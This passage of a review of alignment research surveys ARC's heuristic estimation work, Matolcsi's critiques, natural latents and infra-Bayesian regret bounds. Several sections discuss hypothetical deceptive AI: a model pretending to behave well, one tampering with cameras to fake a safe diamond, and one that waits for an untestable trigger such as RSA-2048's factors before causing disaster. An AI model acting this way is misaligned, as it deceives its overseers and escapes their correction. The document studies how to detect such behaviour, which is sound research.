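One version of the second method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's internal activity on each input into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It then combines each of these parts with every remainder, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. Some of these may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

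Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. This was a setback for ARC, because activation extrapolation was closer to its theory. However, importance sampling depends on a search that can find the dangerous inputs, and Wu and Hilton argued that stronger guarantees would need new methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a likely source of error in quadratic logit decomposition. The decomposition makes its two parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a normally distributed number with mean 0 is uncorrelated with its square.

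### Estimates with unpredictable errors

ARC also continued to look for properties that a good heuristic estimator should have. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all 20 proofs it equals the true sum, 78.

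Now suppose the estimator has to guess, before it reads the first proof, what its estimate will be afterwards. The answer should be 90, because it has no reason to expect a change in either direction. Christiano and colleagues call this property iterated estimation. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

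They also wanted an estimator's errors to be unrelated to its other estimates, since otherwise those estimates could be used to reduce the errors. But an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about itself as a special case, even if it were bad at mathematics.

They therefore tried a more objective standard, which requires errors to average out over a known collection of problems. But for the average product of several correlated normal variables, they showed that calculating a linear estimator that meets this standard is #P-hard, roughly as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. They could calculate approximate versions under certain assumptions. The paper made the wish list more precise but did not produce a general estimator.

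Hilton's overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, connects these projects to "alignment robustness", the problem of keeping a system aligned when its inputs differ from those in training. Its diagram includes some problems that ARC would have to solve together and others of which it would need to solve only one. The overview predates ARC's current goal, so it leaves out much of what ARC now considers central.

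### No outrageous coincidences

All of this work rests on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 conjecture that surprising patterns have reasons. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman took up the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians are sometimes confident in statements that nobody has proved, and turned the idea into a conjecture about computation.

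His setting is reversible circuits, which never give two inputs the same output. A circuit on N bits has 2ᴺ inputs, so there are (2ᴺ)! ways to match inputs to outputs. If a random circuit behaves like a random matching, the chance that it returns every input unchanged is 1 in (2ᴺ)!. For three bits this is 1 in 40,320, and for five about 1 in 10³⁵. A large circuit that does this almost certainly does so for a reason, such as its second half undoing its first. Anyone who knows the reason can check it without trying all 2ᴺ inputs.

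The conjecture is that, for a suitable property P that random circuits almost never have, there is always a short explanation of why a circuit has P when it does. Formally, there is a fast checking algorithm V that takes a circuit C and advice π. If C has P, some reasonably short π makes V accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no π does. V may therefore accept some circuits that lack P. A checker that never made this mistake would provide short proofs for claims about every input to a circuit, and most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

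In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks, which are closer to what ARC cares about. They first needed to know when a random network behaves like a random function. Using a standard approximation for very wide networks, they showed that a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so it fails this condition unless one subtracts that amount. Making the remaining dependence exponentially small may require exponentially wide networks. They took no position on whether their conjecture is true.

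Even if it is true, the explanation might be too hard to find. ARC's plans need the further assumption that an algorithm can build explanations while a network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, the critic of infra-Bayesianism, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its agenda. With ARC's support, he explained why in three posts, starting with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He gave the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of success and said that ARC's researchers usually gave it 10–20%. He admitted that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Xu thought about the plan, so ARC may have had better answers than he reports.

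He doubted the no-coincidence principle even for mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture, for example, says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of +1s and −1s of that size in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Most mathematicians expect it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the argument.

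Matolcsi's greatest concern was what he called empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. An explanation of the network must therefore take some facts as given. But if it can also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it will never reveal a model that is only pretending. He thought that ARC had no way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given, and that it kept postponing the question.

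An ARC researcher replied that a formal theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks would be useful even if the larger plan failed. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that any realistic application would have to deal with empirical regularities. In 2026, a second researcher, who had recently returned to ARC, gave a more definite answer, which was that ARC now takes only facts about the data as given and aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. In 2025, ARC was willing to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact, but it now wants to work out from a chess program's weights how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning.

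This researcher prefers the simplest facts about the data that are sufficient. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This preference largely answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line. The researcher acknowledged that it also makes the task harder, because ARC can no longer set aside an awkward computational fact as inexplicable.

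A related objection concerned how to divide limited resources when searching for explanations. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but have no theory connecting the two. A search that favours deeper explanations might use up its resources rediscovering gravity before explaining the model's plans to deceive people. One commenter suggested copying ordinary training's approach, since training also determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives. Matolcsi answered that training only needs to improve performance, whereas ARC must explain scheming even if scheming contributes nothing to performance.

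ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer needs to choose. It wants one explanation, roughly as large as the model, that covers everything the model has learned. It leaves details with no structure behind them to the estimator, which calculates more of them as it gets more computing time. This removes the choice in theory, but nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a realistic network.

Matolcsi also asked how an explanation could cover things outside the model. If an AI system uses a Python interpreter, explaining its success partly requires explaining why the interpreter works. If it hires people to guard a diamond, the explanation may have to say that they are competent and want to do their job. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is an explanation of the same type, and it fits both an AI that honestly protects the diamond and one that tampers with the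 cameras. The returning researcher said that ARC would learn facts about the environment much as models do. The researcher also agreed that ARC could not guarantee the alignment of AI systems built by other AI systems.

#### Anomalies and false alarms

Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, discusses the plan to flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. ARC often started with an easier case, in which a slow, trusted model always gives the right answer and a fast, untrusted model has learned to match it. The task is to detect when the fast model deviates, without running the slow one. Matolcsi thought even this might be hopeless. A chess program and a search of all possible games often choose the same move, but he could not see how the program's internal activity would correspond to parts of the search.

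Without a trusted model, it is unclear what counts as an anomaly. Suppose a thief attacks the vault with tiny robots, and the AI system defeats them with tiny robots of its own. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in training. Matolcsi expected frequent false alarms even from much more ordinary events, such as a thief using a new kind of drill. A deceptive system could also go undetected, because it might behave well in training and attack later for the same reason, to gain power.

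ARC's response to false alarms relied on tampering being fragile. If an AI system fakes the images from two cameras and someone removes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. Removing half of an honest system's actions may let the thief succeed, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi liked the idea but pointed out that it fails when the thief is also tampering with the cameras, because an honest system that protects only one camera would also leave them showing different things. ARC had no solution to this, and Matolcsi did not see what heuristic arguments added to the method.

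#### Rare disasters

In his third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi called the 2024 experiments a negative result for ARC's methods. To illustrate what those methods would eventually have to do, he imagined giving ChatGPT ten random words and estimating the chance that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thought a reliable estimate was impossible because ChatGPT could produce such a response in so many unlikely ways.

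Correlations in real inputs are a further problem. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 out of every trillion prompts. But untrue prompts may also tend to be unkind, and examining the model may not be enough to work out how often.

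ARC usually answered that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi did not understand what this meant for a probability the model never explicitly considers. If ARC meant a probability that a scheming model uses in its plans, he thought ARC was back to the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Another option is to train a model to reduce the estimated chance that it causes a disaster, without relying on the exact estimate. This could fail if the model causes a disaster only after seeing a signal that nobody can produce in training, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factorise. Any distribution of test inputs that people can describe would give the correct factors almost no probability, so the estimate would be close to zero and training would barely change the model. ARC acknowledged the problem and,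 as far as Matolcsi knew, had no proposed solution.

His objections are detailed, and ARC conceded several of them. But most show that something is missing rather than impossible. He also said he would change his mind somewhat if a single method could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* (2025), by Neyman and colleagues, announced a new direction for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It begins with a detector that decides whether a model's output is catastrophic. Suppose the detector responds only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take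 only about three million.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure can always make up for not sampling its outputs. Let M be a network with weights θ. It takes a randomly chosen question c and a random input x, and the aim is to estimate its average output over x. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation π of about the same length as the weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must satisfy three conditions when it is given π:

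1. It takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over the questions, is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is "mechanistic", so it reasons from the network's structure.

The first two conditions describe what random sampling achieves. If ε is 0.01, sampling runs the network 10,000 times and has a typical error of one hundredth of the output's standard deviation. The question is random because an explanation written for a single question could just contain the answer.

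ARC believes the principle because it thinks a clearly wrong estimate must have a cause. For example, a circuit might output 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Treating the two halves as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8 because both halves use x₂. Once the explanation includes this shared input, the estimator can correct the mistake without samples. Other errors may be due to chance, but if only ten input bits affect a circuit, the estimator can use its time to check all 1,024 combinations.

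A second version of the principle, about finding the explanation, is that for any training method, another algorithm can monitor the training and build a good enough explanation in about the same time. If this is right, aligning a model would roughly double the computation needed to train it. ARC considers the extra computation well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

The 2025 shallow review's entry on ARC, *Heuristic explanations*, gives beating sampling as the current goal. Its claim that success should allow "human-legible" methods is misleading, because ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the networks and possibly as incomprehensible to people, with only the estimator able to use them. The entry also lists Matolcsi's first post among the agenda's outputs rather than among its critiques.

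### What "mechanistic" means

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of the third condition. Michael Winer of ARC explained the idea in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) with an example from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

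Suppose someone evaluates λ at 1,000 random numbers and the results add up to 40. Sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar, and gives

40 / 1,000 = 0.04

A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one value reveals nothing about another. It counts the 1,000 known values and expects the rest to cancel out, so its estimate is

40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

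The mechanistic estimate is much better here. If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average should be about 1/√2³⁰, or 0.00003, above or below zero. Sampling 1,000 values typically gives an error of about 0.03, roughly 1,000 times as large. A mechanistic estimator is allowed to choose its inputs at random, as this one does, but not to assume that the numbers it hasn't checked resemble those it has.

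The estimate's reliability depends on its two assumptions. Winer wrote that mathematicians had proved the first, that +1 and −1 are about equally common. The second, independence, was unproven when he wrote but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis was also open then, but an AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. It implies that the values cancel almost as well as coin flips would, which is the part of independence the estimate needs.

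If the assumptions had been false, the estimate could have been badly wrong, as in ARC's 2022 example of a sample of numbers that all turn out to be 7. ARC holds that any such pattern has a short explanation, which someone could give to the estimator. The principle therefore depends on the claim that such explanations always exist.

### Predicting a network without running it

By late 2025 ARC had algorithms that competed with sampling on several kinds of randomly generated problem. One was to estimate what fraction of a high-dimensional sphere lies on the chosen side of every plane in a random set. Another was to estimate how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula.

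The most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, took networks with random weights and estimated their average output on normally distributed inputs. They used cumulant propagation, ARC's 2022 extension of covariance propagation to larger groups of quantities. The algorithm has four steps:

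1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. Use the first layer's weights to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. Approximate the activation function by a polynomial that is accurate for a normal distribution with the right mean and variance, and use it to estimate the cumulants after the function.
4. Repeat for each layer and read off the mean of the final output.

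A tiny network shows where errors come from. Two independent neurons each receive a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The next neuron receives twice the first output minus the second, which has mean 0.40 and variance 5 × 0.34 = 1.7. These values are exact apart from rounding. The simplest way to estimate that neuron's average output after ReLU is to treat its input as normally distributed, which gives about 0.74. The true average is about 0.65, because the input combines only two quantities, neither of them ever negative, and so is not normally distributed.

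In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of such quantities, and their sum is much closer to normal. Higher cumulants then correct most of the remaining difference. If the network has n neurons per layer and the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their best algorithm needs about n/ε² operations, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they used ReLU in their main experiments. To measure the errors, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With 256 neurons per layer, their best versions compared with sampling as follows:

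| Hidden layers | Result for the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | squared error about 10–100 times smaller |
| 8 | worse than sampling once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a network's final value would exceed a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would need. Its typical error was under 30% even for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, which are far too small to measure with that many samples. It beat every baseline they tested until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller than that. This is a much better result than ARC had in 2024, although it was for random networks instead of trained language models.

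Other researchers had already used covariances in this way, and one group had trained small networks with them. ARC extended the method to cumulants of any order and worked out how large the errors would be. That analysis led to two changes in the algorithm, without which the error did not shrink as the networks got wider.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations, which favours the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice because they did not seriously try to optimise them for real hardware. They expect more engineering to fix this. The poor results in deeper networks are a more basic limitation, and ARC does not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows along with width.

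In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) later invited others to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. One entrant reported that language models had done almost all of the work on their submission, including the ideas and experiments. Problems like this suit AI systems well because anyone can measure whether a new algorithm has a smaller error.

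### From random networks to trained ones

Every network starts with random weights, so ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. Training can make a few of them important, and the algorithm would need extra input specifying which ones to track.

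ARC has tried training a network with its estimates. Wu and colleagues took a random network with 16 neurons per layer and trained one with eight per layer to imitate it, without using any sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect their estimates became less accurate as the weights stopped being random. If ARC solved this problem, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that had never happened in any test.

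ARC has also made progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. The method assumes a very wide hidden layer and uses large tables of numbers as extra input, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn during training. In 2025 ARC still had no efficient way to add up all the terms calculated from those tables.

For networks in general, ARC's main idea is that the advice should be a compressed description of the weights. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to recreate it. That description is very short, but using it would take an enormous amount of computation, so the advice might also need longer descriptions that are faster to run. ARC no longer thinks the original version of this idea works quite as stated. For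 example, a network might scramble its weights with a hard-to-reverse function before using them, and then it would be more useful to compress the scrambled weights.

Winer wrote that ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". He also explained why ARC needs to watch training and cannot just analyse the finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite a program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, reading them would be useless, but someone who had watched the structure form might still have a record of it.

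Real data are also a difficulty, because the algorithm for random networks relies on an exact mathematical description of its inputs, which nobody has for the questions people ask a chatbot. Winer thinks it is safe to learn about such inputs from samples, because nature has not been optimised to fool anyone, whereas a model might have been. ARC had spent little time on this problem but now regards it as a set of well-defined technical questions.

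ARC had worked even less on deciding what a model should be aligned to, which Winer called the most neglected part of the agenda. He favours an AI system that helps people stay safe and learn, and leaves hard questions to their future judgement. The system would also have to improve the world without manipulating the people who judge it. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC has largely set aside for now, might help with this.

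Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He is confident that trained networks have mechanistic explanations, but thinks finding them probably won't be as easy as training the networks. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

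## 2023 to 2026: natural latents and new infra-Bayesian results

In 2023 critics found that Wentworth's results applied only to infinite systems, and Matolcsi called the guarantees for Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents weak. Wentworth and Kosoy have since published mathematics that answers part of this criticism.

### Two conditions for a shared concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for concepts that one agent can always translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob both learn to predict the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and their predictions agree. Each uses a hidden variable, or latent, to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related, and the two latents may be quite different. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. She cannot see inside Bob's model, so the guarantee has to cover every latent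 he might be using.

A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation.* For someone who knows the latent, X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂.
2. *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close. Measuring either of two well-separated pieces of the gas gives the temperature precisely. Once the temperature is known, the exact state of the molecules in one piece does not help predict the state of the molecules in the other.

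Real examples rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure, in bits, how far a latent falls short of each one. For redundancy, the error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be on or off, and two sensors each report its state correctly nine times in ten. The state mediates between the reports because the sensors err independently. But a single report leaves 0.47 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about the state, so the state is not redundant.

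If X₁ and X₂ are instead batches of 25 reports each, the majority in a batch is wrong less than one time in a million. The machine's state is then a natural latent to a very good approximation. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into two large batches like this because their error bounds get worse as the number of separate observations increases.

### What the theorems guarantee

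Their first theorem is that any latent that mediates between the observations determines any latent that is redundant across them. If a latent Λ′ is redundant, the observations X₁ and X₂ both contain it. Everything they have in common must go through the mediator Λ, so Λ must contain Λ′ as well.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. As a result, it contains every other redundant latent, and every other mediator contains it, which makes it the smallest mediator. Two natural latents for the same observations must therefore contain the same information.

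The main theorem applies this to Alice and Bob, assuming that they make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that each one's latent is a mediator. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" follows from the first theorem. For the "only if", Bob may use X₁ as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He may also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice can be sure of recovering her latent from Bob's only if it can be worked out from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition. If each sensor gives only one report, for example, Bob could use the first sensor's report as his latent, and Alice could not reliably recover the machine's state from it.

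Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. Someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

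By the theorem, the bias must determine the median to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

A more careful version of the proof halves this to 0.058. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06.

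Neither variable in this example is quite a natural latent. The median is not a mediator, because it shows only that heads were in the majority. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, which can't be predicted from the median alone. The exact bias is a mediator, but it can't be determined exactly from a finite number of flips. Rounding the bias is a compromise, because finer rounding makes the value harder to recover from one batch and coarser rounding leaves more of the correlation between batches unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls, but they do not calculate how good the approximation is.

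### Which objections remain

These theorems largely resolve the objection about infinite systems that Jenner and colleagues and Soares had raised separately. They apply to two ordinary observations, with explicit errors. In principle, one could calculate whether "window" is a natural latent between two photographs of a house.

The objection about the choice of variables is still open, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. In the 2023 example of two particles that are always on the same side of a point, the natural latent depends on this division. If the observations are the two positions, either one reveals both the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, so the natural latent is the complete state of the system. If the observations are instead the centre of mass and the distance, they are independent and the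 natural latent is empty. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to two agents who divide the system differently.

The theorems also don't solve the problem of encoding, which Wentworth had called his main focus in 2023. If Bob's latent were a scrambled copy of X₁, it would still be a mediator and Alice's would still be a function of it, but she could not read it. Wentworth and Lorell describe the result as translatability in principle, and note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, which is much of the task for someone trying to find human concepts in a neural network.

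A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared quantity and are independent given that quantity. The two single sensor reports have no such quantity, because every combination of reports is possible. The theorems show what follows if a concept is a natural latent, but they don't show that "tree" is one, let alone a more abstract concept such as "justice".

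A more technical weakness is that the theorems allow small errors in mediation and redundancy but require Alice and Bob to agree exactly in their predictions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits. Alice is certain that they are independent, so her natural latent is empty. Bob thinks there is one chance in a thousand that X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. If Alice is right, each pair of strings provides on average less than 0.002 bits of evidence against Bob's model, so the two models are very hard to tell apart. Yet in Bob's model the strings share about 1,000 bits of information, and an empty latent accounts for none of it.

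Wentworth and Lorell had raised this problem themselves in 2024, when they found that natural latents are not robust to mixing in a tiny share of another distribution. The problem matters because no two people, and certainly no person and AI system, make exactly the same predictions. The example is extreme because it relies on a rare event with enormous consequences for the strings. Everyday concepts may be much more stable, but the 2025 theorems do not prove that they are.

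### Do minds converge on natural latents?

Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that must predict one thing from another through a narrow internal channel will tend to pass the latent through that channel. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that cannot rely on any single input will tend to track it. Both arguments are plausible, but they are intuitions about learning systems, which the theorems do not model. One commenter had pointed out the same gap in 2023.

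Most of the support for convergence is empirical. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a fairly short list of things a word could mean. Neural networks contain many components that people can interpret. Developers can often merge separately trained networks or graft part of one onto another, which would be surprising if each represented the world in its own way. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Huh and colleagues' 2024 paper on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", and conclude that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

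This is decent evidence for convergence in general, although networks might converge only because they learn from similar human-made data with similar methods. It is weak evidence about natural latents in particular, because two networks could represent the world in similar ways using variables that fail both conditions. To test the theory directly, researchers would have to take a variable that a network uses, choose two sets of observations and measure the errors in mediation and redundancy. The experiment on handwritten digits that Jenner and colleagues proposed in 2023 was close to this.

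### The case for partial hypotheses, restated

Kosoy's agenda starts from the problem of learners whose hypotheses are all false. Brittany Gelb restated this motivation in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), partly with the example of a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the learner's forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast its hypotheses allow.

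Suppose that the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. After 15 flips, ten of which were tails, the learner gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 65%. The next 16 flips are all heads, so the learner comes to favour heads, but the 32 flips after that are all tails. Each run is long enough to reverse the forecast, so the learner never arrives at a good approximation, however much data it sees.

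Gelb's other example concerns an opponent, Omega, who is very good at predicting. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and Omega chooses which one to ask. A player who bets on the answer wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance on each question, so he bets. But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets, so it asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his average result is

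0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475

He could avoid this by believing that his bet changes the true answer, but that would be odd. Infra-Bayesian Ingrid makes no assumption about how Omega picks the question. Her set of distributions includes one in which Omega always picks badly for her, so she would lose by betting in the worst case, and she declines.

A reader doubted that a complex world is necessarily a problem for a simple learner. In the reader's example, the true rule is either "the size of the largest group of points in this network that are all connected" or "the size of the largest group with no connections". Both are very hard to calculate for large networks, yet a learner that can choose its own examples can tell them apart by asking about one network in which every point is connected to every other. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no hypothesis class that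 people could specify and a machine could feasibly learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. This is hard to dispute and is enough to motivate the research, but it doesn't establish how much a learner with only partial hypotheses can achieve.

### Bounds on regret

In 2021 Kosoy had explicit bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses by not knowing the truth, only for some toy settings. Her *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) extended them to a large class of bandit problems, in which a learner chooses one of several actions each round, sees an outcome and receives a reward.

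In an ordinary bandit problem, each arm has a fixed distribution of outcomes. In Kosoy's version, a hypothesis gives each arm a set of distributions, and an adversary may choose a different member of the set every round. Suppose each arm draws a red, green or blue ball, which pays 1, 0.5 or 0 respectively. A hypothesis might fix each arm's chance of red but leave the split between green and blue open. An arm with a 40% chance of red would then pay 0.4 on average in the worst case, where all the other balls are blue, and 0.7 if they were all green.

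The regret over T rounds is T times the best worst-case value of any arm, minus the learner's expected total reward. Kosoy studied the linear case, in which one list of unknown numbers determines the constraints on all the arms, so pulling one arm can give information about the others. She showed that a learner can keep its regret roughly proportional to √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound does not depend on the number of arms or outcomes. It gets worse if the constraints meet the edge of the range of possible probabilities at a shallow angle, because a small error about the constraints can then greatly change the worst case.

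Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, improved this result and placed it in a general theory. In the linear case, their bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in which the hypotheses can vary, as in the classical problem, whereas the earlier bound grew with the square of that number.

The general theory adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for ordinary learning problems. Roughly, the coefficient measures how much a learner could lose under hypotheses that its planned actions cannot distinguish from what it currently believes. If it is small, the learner can always find actions that either earn a good reward or teach it something.

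For sets of distributions, "cannot distinguish" is not symmetric. If a learner expects exactly 50% heads, "between 40% and 60%" could also be true, because the adversary is free to choose 50%. But a learner that allows anything between 40% and 60% could not be confident that "exactly 50%" is true. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure whether one set nearly fits inside the other. Their upper and lower bounds do not meet, but if estimation is feasible, they are close enough to determine which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows more slowly than some fixed power of T with an exponent below 1.

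The learner also needs a way to form its estimates, and estimates that agree with the true hypothesis can still be too high. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is in fact always 0.8. A learner that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis, so it has no reason to change, even though the reward is always lower than it predicted. Appel and Kosoy's solution works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that makes money when the market's predictions conflict with it, and an extra, pessimistic bettor makes money whenever the predicted rewards are too high. The market sets its prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can profit indefinitely, because its wealth can't exceed that total, so both kinds of error must stay small.

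Several hypotheses can be true at once in this framework, and the learner eventually does about as well as the best of them guarantees. If a coin's chance of heads never falls below 0.7, then "at least 0.5" and "at least 0.7" are both true. A learner that considers both and is paid 1 for each correct bet on heads must eventually earn an average of about 0.7 or more. This strengthens the earlier reply to the charge that infra-Bayesian agents are too pessimistic. The learner still gains nothing from a regularity that none of its hypotheses describes, the weakness behind Matolcsi's complaint.

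### From single choices to sequences

In a bandit problem, each pull leaves the next one unchanged. Appel and Kosoy also studied a form of reinforcement learning in which actions change the state of the world. There are S states and A actions, the learner plays T episodes of H steps each, and the adversary has some freedom over which state comes next. One of their examples is a robot that works around people. The robot can predict fairly well how objects will move, but people may react to it in ways that no fixed probabilities describe.

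The best earlier bound on regret in this setting was roughly H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3), and the new one is roughly H × √(S³ × A × T). The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes, T, but faster with the number of states, S. The older bound has an extra factor of H only because that work allowed larger rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷ × A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. The improvement is therefore mostly theoretical, and the requirement to list every state rules out anything like the physical world.

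Even so, these results partly address one of Matolcsi's objections. The theory now has explicit bounds for two standard families of problems, and these bounds match or approach the rates that learning theorists expect without an adversary. The results don't address his other objection, that real AI systems may not resemble infra-Bayesian agents.

### Predicting with sets

Two months later, Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, dropped the probabilities and kept the sets. A learner sees a series of situations and predicts what comes next by giving a set of possible labels. For example, if a file of Python code starts with "2=", the next character must be another "=". After "2==", many characters are legal, but "#" is not. Someone who knew the language's grammar could list the legal characters without knowing how likely each one is.

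If the true hypothesis allows the set h(x) in situation x, and the label that appears is y, a prediction α is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h(x)

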